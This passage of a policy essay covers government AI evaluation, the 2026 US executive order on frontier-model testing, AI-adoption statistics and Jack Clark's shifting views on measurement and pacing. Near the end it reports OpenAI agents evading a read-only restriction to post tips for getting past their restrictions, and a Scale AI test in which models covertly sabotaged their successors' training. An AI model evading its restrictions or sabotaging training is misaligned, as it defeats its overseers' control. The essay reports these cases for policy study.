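| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek came close to Opus 4.6 or beat it on the first three tests, which are well known. It fell well behind on the last three, two of which use non-public tasks. The centre had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that favoured American companies. On the combined scale, GPT-5.5 had roughly fourteen times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

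This is good evidence for Whittlestone and Clark's claim that governments should develop their own measures, since anyone relying on DeepSeek's figures would have thought the two countries nearly level. Some of the centre's results were also inconvenient for Lutnick. In 2025 it found that an American model did similar work for 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

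In July the centre assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its overall ability was similar to that of an American model released six months earlier, but its cyber ability was similar to that of one released only four months earlier, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). This agrees with AISI's estimate, so two governments have reached similar answers with their own tests. The difference between the two American figures also supports Clark's old warning about single scores, because an official who saw only the overall lag would overestimate how much time defenders have.

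The comparisons do not quite serve the 2021 paper's aim of having each government learn about its own research. The centre uses American models mainly as a yardstick for Chinese ones, and says much less publicly about the American models' faults.

Even this flow of information is now in doubt. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Cairncross was among the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about these reports later that month. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out three weeks after his letter, so any ban was not absolute. But by November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing research. The centre still issues guidance. NIST lists recent advice on responding to incidents during training and testing,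 and a draft on measuring whether AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. These documents explain how to measure AI but contain no results that would put pressure on a particular company.

### Was Washington forewarned in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Many of the flaws it found were ten or twenty years old, and one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. In a passage quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, the company explained that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

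The US government had some means of anticipating this. CAISI had a 2024 agreement with Anthropic that allowed early access to models, and AISI's simulated cyberattacks had shown models improving steadily up to February. The agreement does not prove that officials used that access for this model, or that anyone warned the White House. Officials also could not have predicted from the trend which release would matter. If Anthropic had not aimed for the ability, it could have warned the government only after running its own tests, however frank it was.

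The official response took about two months. It began with the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, almost a month after Anthropic's announcement. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House invited AI executives to a ceremony for an executive order, then abruptly postponed the signing. President Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days of early access to a model, and the final text cut this to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

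The order itself, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a testing system with other departments. It works as follows:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks of AI's cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models exceed it and are therefore "covered frontier models".
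3. A developer may ask whether a model still in development is covered, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who also get the model early, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the government may see a model more than 30 days before its public release. Developers can decline to take part, and the order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

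Parts of the order seem to have been prepared in advance. The final text followed a full draft and negotiation over its main terms. The order also set up a clearing house for finding and repairing software flaws, which was a sensible response to Mythos's capabilities. But it left officials two months to design the tests, the threshold and the rules for access. According to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, some in the administration also thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A government with an established monitoring programme would have had less to design from scratch.

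The government's next steps were more clearly improvised. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

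Whittlestone and Clark predicted that governments without monitoring would be caught by surprise and make hurried rules. The events of June fit the prediction about hurried rules fairly well, though the rules came by order and letter rather than legislation. Whether the American government was caught by surprise for lack of monitoring is harder to judge, because it did have a testing body. That body had $10 million and lost two directors in four months, which made it a limited version of what they proposed.

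### Adoption and jobs

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark also asked governments to count AI systems in each sector and to anticipate changes in jobs. The United States could use an existing survey for this, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It covers about 1.2 million businesses, in groups that take turns to answer every two weeks. The Bureau has used it to ask about AI since September 2023. At first, 3.7 per cent of businesses said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Early results ranged from about 1 per cent in construction and farming to 18 per cent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. By early August 2025 the overall figure was 9.7 per cent.

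The government has a regular statistical series on firms' use of AI, broken down by sector, which is close to what Whittlestone and Clark wanted. It measures the spread of AI better than its effects. A firm where one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot gives the same "yes" as a firm that has automated its call centre. Officials also can't tell from that answer whether a firm has stopped hiring junior staff.

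In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to modernise the government's economic data, including the Census Bureau's surveys, so that officials could prepare for large changes in the economy. The administration partly met this request in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the statistical agencies to study AI's effects on employment with data they already collected, and the Labor Department to create a research hub. That November Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Companies might find such layoffs hard to identify, and would have reasons to blame AI for cuts they wanted anyway or to avoid mentioning it. But existing surveys are unlikely to show why a particular job disappeared, so to find out, the government probably has to ask the employer.

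### Voluntary or compulsory access

The same question arises for frontier models, and *The Closing Window* makes the fullest case for compulsion. Its author, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, says governments may one day want to halt the training of dangerous AI, and would then need to know where the specialised chips are and how they are being used. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips, mostly in a few large data centres that officials could monitor. But the finished model runs on a few chips, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted.

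On this view, testing a model 30 days before release comes too late, because the dangerous step is training it. Barnett therefore calls for compulsory reporting, and suggests adding outside audits, interviews with staff and perhaps resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. He wants governments to act early because nobody can say in advance when it will be too late to regain control.

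Barnett's own evidence raises difficulties for his plan. He cites estimates that developers cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of between three and sixty each year. If the true figure is near sixty, a register of large computers will soon miss many important models. He also concedes that researchers cannot yet translate benchmark results into a level of risk, so compulsory reports might give officials numbers they could not interpret. He calls the present cost of his proposals relatively small but does not estimate it.

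The White House opposes new duties mainly on economic grounds. In the June order, it credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". There are also practical arguments against new duties. By May 2026 five leading developers had agreed to testing without a law. Compulsory reporting might discourage companies from running tests, as Mulani and Whittlestone had feared, and a statute with fixed thresholds could quickly become outdated.

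These arguments count more against a badly designed reporting law than against any reporting law. Congress could require companies to report and leave the technical thresholds to NIST, which could revise them. Voluntary agreements also depend on continued goodwill and on who is president. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not explained how it would check that they complied. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration in October to mandate safety standards and independent testing.

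The administration has still used some compulsion. Besides ordering Anthropic to suspend exports, it asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the new reviews "nominally voluntary", since a company that has seen a competitor lose access to its foreign customers may not feel free to refuse. This is arguably worse for companies than a modest duty to report, because they cannot know beforehand what will trigger an order. It is not much better for the government, which was willing to force a model off the market but had not required the developer to show it to officials first.

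## Clark's return to the idea in Import AI

Since 2016 Clark has written more than 480 issues of Import AI, a newsletter that summarises new AI research, comments on why each item matters and usually ends with a short piece of science fiction. In *Import AI 377*, he explained that he is often openly unsure about policy, partly in reaction to colleagues who make "overconfident statements about things they haven't thought that hard about". He has been more consistent about measurement than about any other subject.

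### Before and after the paper

In February 2019 OpenAI, where Clark then worked, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent text. It at first released only part of the technology for fear of misuse. In the announcement, OpenAI suggested that governments "more systematically monitor the societal impact and diffusion of AI technologies" and measure how the systems' capabilities progressed. These two tasks became the two halves of the 2021 proposal, but OpenAI did not say who in government should do them, or how.

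In *Import AI 220* (October 2020), Clark discussed a blog post on why benchmarks disappoint. When a system nears the top score, people discover how narrow the test was, because the first system to pass may be a specialist. Researchers then race to beat a harder benchmark, which weakens the link between a high score and general intelligence. Clark proposed using ever larger collections of tests. He also called for "measurement infrastructure" within governments, and wrote that before anyone can regulate AI, "we need to be able to measure and assess it".

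Clark presented his paper with Whittlestone to Import AI readers in September 2021. In 2023 he returned to information and AI governance in a handbook chapter and supported Anthropic's request for more NIST funding.

### The 2024 essay

In a June 2024 essay, Clark looked back at GPT-2. OpenAI had predicted that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. Clark found that all of this had happened, but later than expected, with far better models and with less effect. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not foreseen, was producing low-grade text to make money online.

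Clark criticized his own earlier thinking. He wrote that OpenAI had expected misuse to come from people as skilled and well funded as itself, but misuse mostly spread after products like ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. OpenAI had run an experiment on machine-written news but none on impersonation. He also suspected that holding GPT-2 back had provoked other groups into building and releasing copies.

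Clark argued that restricting the technology would not have worked for long anyway, because you "cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in five years. A public estimate put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019. To be cautious, Clark doubled both that figure and his own estimate of $250 for 2024. This gave a fall from $100,000 to $500, a factor of 200 in five years, or nearly three each year.

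He concluded that people in AI policy should promote a few ideas that would be good in any future, instead of designing rules around one confident forecast. He also wrote that "policy is a ratchet", because governments rarely give power back, so whatever power they receive now is the least they will have later. He had therefore come to disagree with proposals for licences to develop AI, restrictions on large open models, a worldwide pause and new bureaucracies. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning, because he thought it had discouraged the building of reactors.

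When Clark reread the 2019 announcement, he still believed in its sentence about monitoring. Many disputes over AI policy stem from different assumptions about how fast particular capabilities will improve. He therefore reasoned that, whatever happened, it would help if more people tracked those capabilities, including some with links to government. He doubted that a sensible discussion was possible without good facts, though they would not guarantee one. He thought significant regulation might be necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected, but he was not sure that anyone had calculated its cost.

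### Is measurement good in every future?

Clark's reasoning is a good argument for measuring AI rather than doing nothing, but a weaker one for choosing measurement over stronger rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that measurement is worth 1 more than doing nothing whether AI is mild or dangerous, while licensing is worth 2 less if AI is mild and 10 more if it is dangerous. Only measurement is better than doing nothing in both cases. But if p is the probability of danger, licensing has an expected value of 10p − 2(1 − p), which is greater than 1 once p exceeds a quarter. Someone who thinks danger fairly likely therefore has good reason to want more than measurement, and a government can both measure and license.

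The power to monitor might also grow. Officials who begin by testing products acquire staff, budgets and knowledge that a later government could use for other purposes, and Whittlestone and Clark openly wanted governments to gain influence. By his own logic, Clark should have counted this risk as a drawback.

In practice, monitoring has not yet led to much more government power. Britain's AISI has gained no regulatory powers, and its American counterpart has gone quiet, so a monitoring body can shrink as well as grow. How much power officials gain also depends on the kind of monitoring. Testing a product that anyone can buy gives them little hold over its maker. A legal duty to report on unreleased models would give them much more, but Clark's 2024 argument supports such a duty far less well than it supports testing public products.

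### From caution to pacing

In April 2025 Clark, in *Import AI 410*, imagined a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a war, inflation and terrorist plots when an earnest young person with a PhD announces that "something akin to god" is coming in two years. Clark went through the policymaker's options and their drawbacks. An AI safety institute would take scarce staff away from other work, or need new money that other deserving groups also wanted. Voluntary commitments would require negotiating with companies that assign more people to the talks and have "all the high quality information about the technology".

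The essay discusses the downside of measuring AI if it turns out to matter less than Clark expects, which the 2024 argument left out. It also gives a reason to measure AI even if no law is planned, since a government without its own information will struggle to negotiate a useful promise.

By that October, Clark wanted AI companies to be forced to share information. In a speech at a conference in Berkeley, published in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025), he told people who were anxious about jobs to "force us to share economic data". He said people worried about mental health or child safety should force companies to monitor their platforms for harm and share the results. He expected a crisis of some kind and wanted transparency rules in place first. Four years earlier, he and Whittlestone had specifically declined to ask for privileged access to company information.

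In *Import AI 446* (February 2026), Clark endorsed a proposal by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt to invest in measurement technology. Steinhardt cites examples from other fields: carbon dioxide records helped people think about climate change, Covid tests helped governments decide how to respond, and satellite images of methane can change the incentives of companies that build gas infrastructure. For AI, Steinhardt wants better accounting of computing power, cheaper evaluations of AI agents, and audit tools that protect a company's private information.

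The audit tools could ease Clark's worry about power. If an inspector can check one fact about a model without seeing the rest, the government gains less leverage and the company has less reason to refuse. Steinhardt thinks measurement mainly lacks people, because it is less glamorous than building models and requires both technical skill and an understanding of governance. Clark suggested that philanthropists and other funders might have to pay for more of this work, though in 2021 he had wanted governments to lead it.

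In the summer, about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, which means deliberately slowing the automation of AI research if necessary. In *Import AI 467*, Clark called such statements essential and acknowledged that some levels of machine intelligence "might be, for now, too dangerous to reach for". In *Import AI 468*, published in August, Clark (2026) compared AI development to a car with an accelerator, no brake and hardly any instruments.

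That August issue also describes a result that complicates the claim that measurement helps in every future. In *Racing to Ruin*, researchers at MIT and Columbia model two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Each would like to stop, but only after the other has. If they trust each other very little, they race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Improving monitoring can then make things worse at first, because a firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped can wait and see, so neither stops first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

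The model is about firms watching each other, and it assumes the risk of disaster is known, which it isn't. Still, it is a clear case where a little more transparency could do harm. Clark concluded from it that any slowdown would need both shared information and ways to verify it, as in nuclear arms control.

Clark's language was even stronger by the autumn. *Import AI 480* defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. On 17 October, Clark had told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. He called for "unusual and serious rules for this technology and the companies building it", and said that the world would need to "pace or otherwise control its development".

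Clark's view of stronger intervention has changed. In 2024 he wrote that nobody could control a technology that was becoming cheaper so quickly, and two years later he wanted to control it. The positions are partly compatible, because the price fell for models of GPT-2's ability, while pacing would apply to the newest models, which few companies can afford to train. But a limit on a few large companies might not hold for long. Clark also reported in issue 478 that one researcher at the start-up Mirendil had trained a model close to the best open ones in three and a half months for under $10 million.

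Clark does not mention licences or a new agency in the Bangkok lecture, so he may still object to both. In issue 473 he summarised a research agenda on pacing AI. One argument it lists against pacing is that a bad regime is hard to undo, with nuclear power as the example. Clark had used the same example in 2024. Now he expected governments to slow AI somehow anyway, and he wanted researchers to prepare precise tools so that governments would not have to use crude ones.

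The change also rests on a forecast of when AI will be able to fully automate its own improvement. In October, Clark moved his expected date from 2028 to 2027 after reading about TasteVal, a benchmark of how well models design and interpret experiments. Its results suggested that this ability had doubled every three months since December 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months. Clark had warned in 2024, however, that people like him were bad at predicting timing.

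Measurement is getting harder, as another story from the lecture shows. Physicists compiled 50 unpublished problems for a test called TheoPhysEval, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the physicists rechecked the answers on which they and the model disagreed, they found several mistakes of their own, and the model's score rose to 98 per cent. Clark presented this as progress in science, but it is more troubling for a government tester, because the experts who wrote the answer key made more mistakes than the model.

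### Delay and self-interest

Clark said in 2020 that measurement must come before regulation. His remark is open to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's objection that demands for evidence can delay rules that people already need. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wants to start with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and use the evidence they produce to write binding rules later. Yet he also expects powerful AI within a year or two, which Transformer thinks leaves governments too little time to do both in sequence. Amodei defends his approach on the grounds that overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater".

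The objection is a good one against measuring first and deciding what to do later. Legislators could answer it by deciding in advance how they will respond to a given test result. The agenda on pacing that Clark summarised includes the questions of who should have the authority to declare that a threshold has been crossed, and how much error they should accept in order to act quickly. If a law settled those questions beforehand, measurement would shorten the delay; otherwise, an industry could keep asking for more studies before the government acted.

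The second objection is that Anthropic has something to gain. The day after the Berkeley speech appeared in the newsletter, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied to a post by Clark, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said hurt start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

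Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a public reply to Sacks, quoted in Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, he wrote that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and the need for a federal standard.

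This doesn't really answer the charge, since a company can consult start-ups and still profit from the rules it recommends. Clark had made much the same point six months earlier, when he warned policymakers that companies that don't fight a new law will try to shape it to their advantage. But in 2024 he had argued against licensing, the kind of rule most likely to keep new competitors out. Gizmodo found little evidence that Anthropic alone had caused the state laws, though Anthropic's lobbying spending had nearly tripled in a quarter, to $910,000. Sacks had interests as well, since his firm had invested in a start-up that makes AI tools for federal contractors.

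Government tests of products already on sale would cost a start-up almost nothing, but compulsory reports would add an expense that a large company can spread over many more customers. Sacks's charge is therefore stronger against what Clark asked for in 2025 than against the 2021 paper, unless the law exempts small developers.

### Measurement outside government

Despite the paper's warning about private measurement, Clark has since built several teams at Anthropic that measure dangerous capabilities and AI's effects on society and the economy. They produce the Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025 and sorts anonymised conversations with the company's model, Claude, by kind of work. No statistical office has such data, and Anthropic publishes part of it. But the index covers only people who use Claude, and Anthropic funds it and chooses the questions.

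Clark's lecture in Bangkok showed how a company's figures can fill a gap in public data. He told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Anthropic produced that figure with its own modelling, assuming that AI would learn to do a broad range of tasks alone and spread quickly through the economy. The figure may be right, but a finance ministry without its own data would struggle to dispute it.

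METR and Epoch AI are non-profit organisations that measure AI, and they are more independent. METR is best known for estimating the length of task that a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it relies on them for access to unreleased models. Epoch publishes data on models, chips and data centres, and its independence has also had limits. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, and Epoch did not disclose this publicly until December 2024. Clark cited FrontierMath in Bangkok, where he said that the best score had risen from 2 to 94 per cent. Readers should have known about OpenAI's funding from the start, although it does not make the scores wrong.

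METR and Epoch also work together. In 2026 they released MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. As Clark reported, Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251, and they think a person would have needed two to 17 weeks. METR and Epoch published 22 of the 25 programs so that outsiders can repeat most of the test.

Like AISI, these groups can look inside a company only if it lets them, and companies do not volunteer everything. In issue 472, Clark wrote that outside researchers had found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI had meant the agents to read the web but not write to it, but they found a way to post and used the wiki to share answers and tips for getting past their restrictions. This happened in mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers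 believe that OpenAI noticed at the time. The company has since acknowledged the incident and said that it is working out when to share others like it. The researchers worked from public web pages, with even less access than a customer has.

Private groups have not taken over the field either, though Whittlestone and Clark feared they might. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes how scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American national laboratory, tested whether AI agents notice that the simulator they have been given for an experiment is wrong. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. In issue 481, he reported on a test by the company Scale AI in which models secretly tried to sabotage the training of their successors and planted the sabotage in 135 of 374 attempts. AISI, a government body, had done related work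 on covert sabotage a few months earlier.
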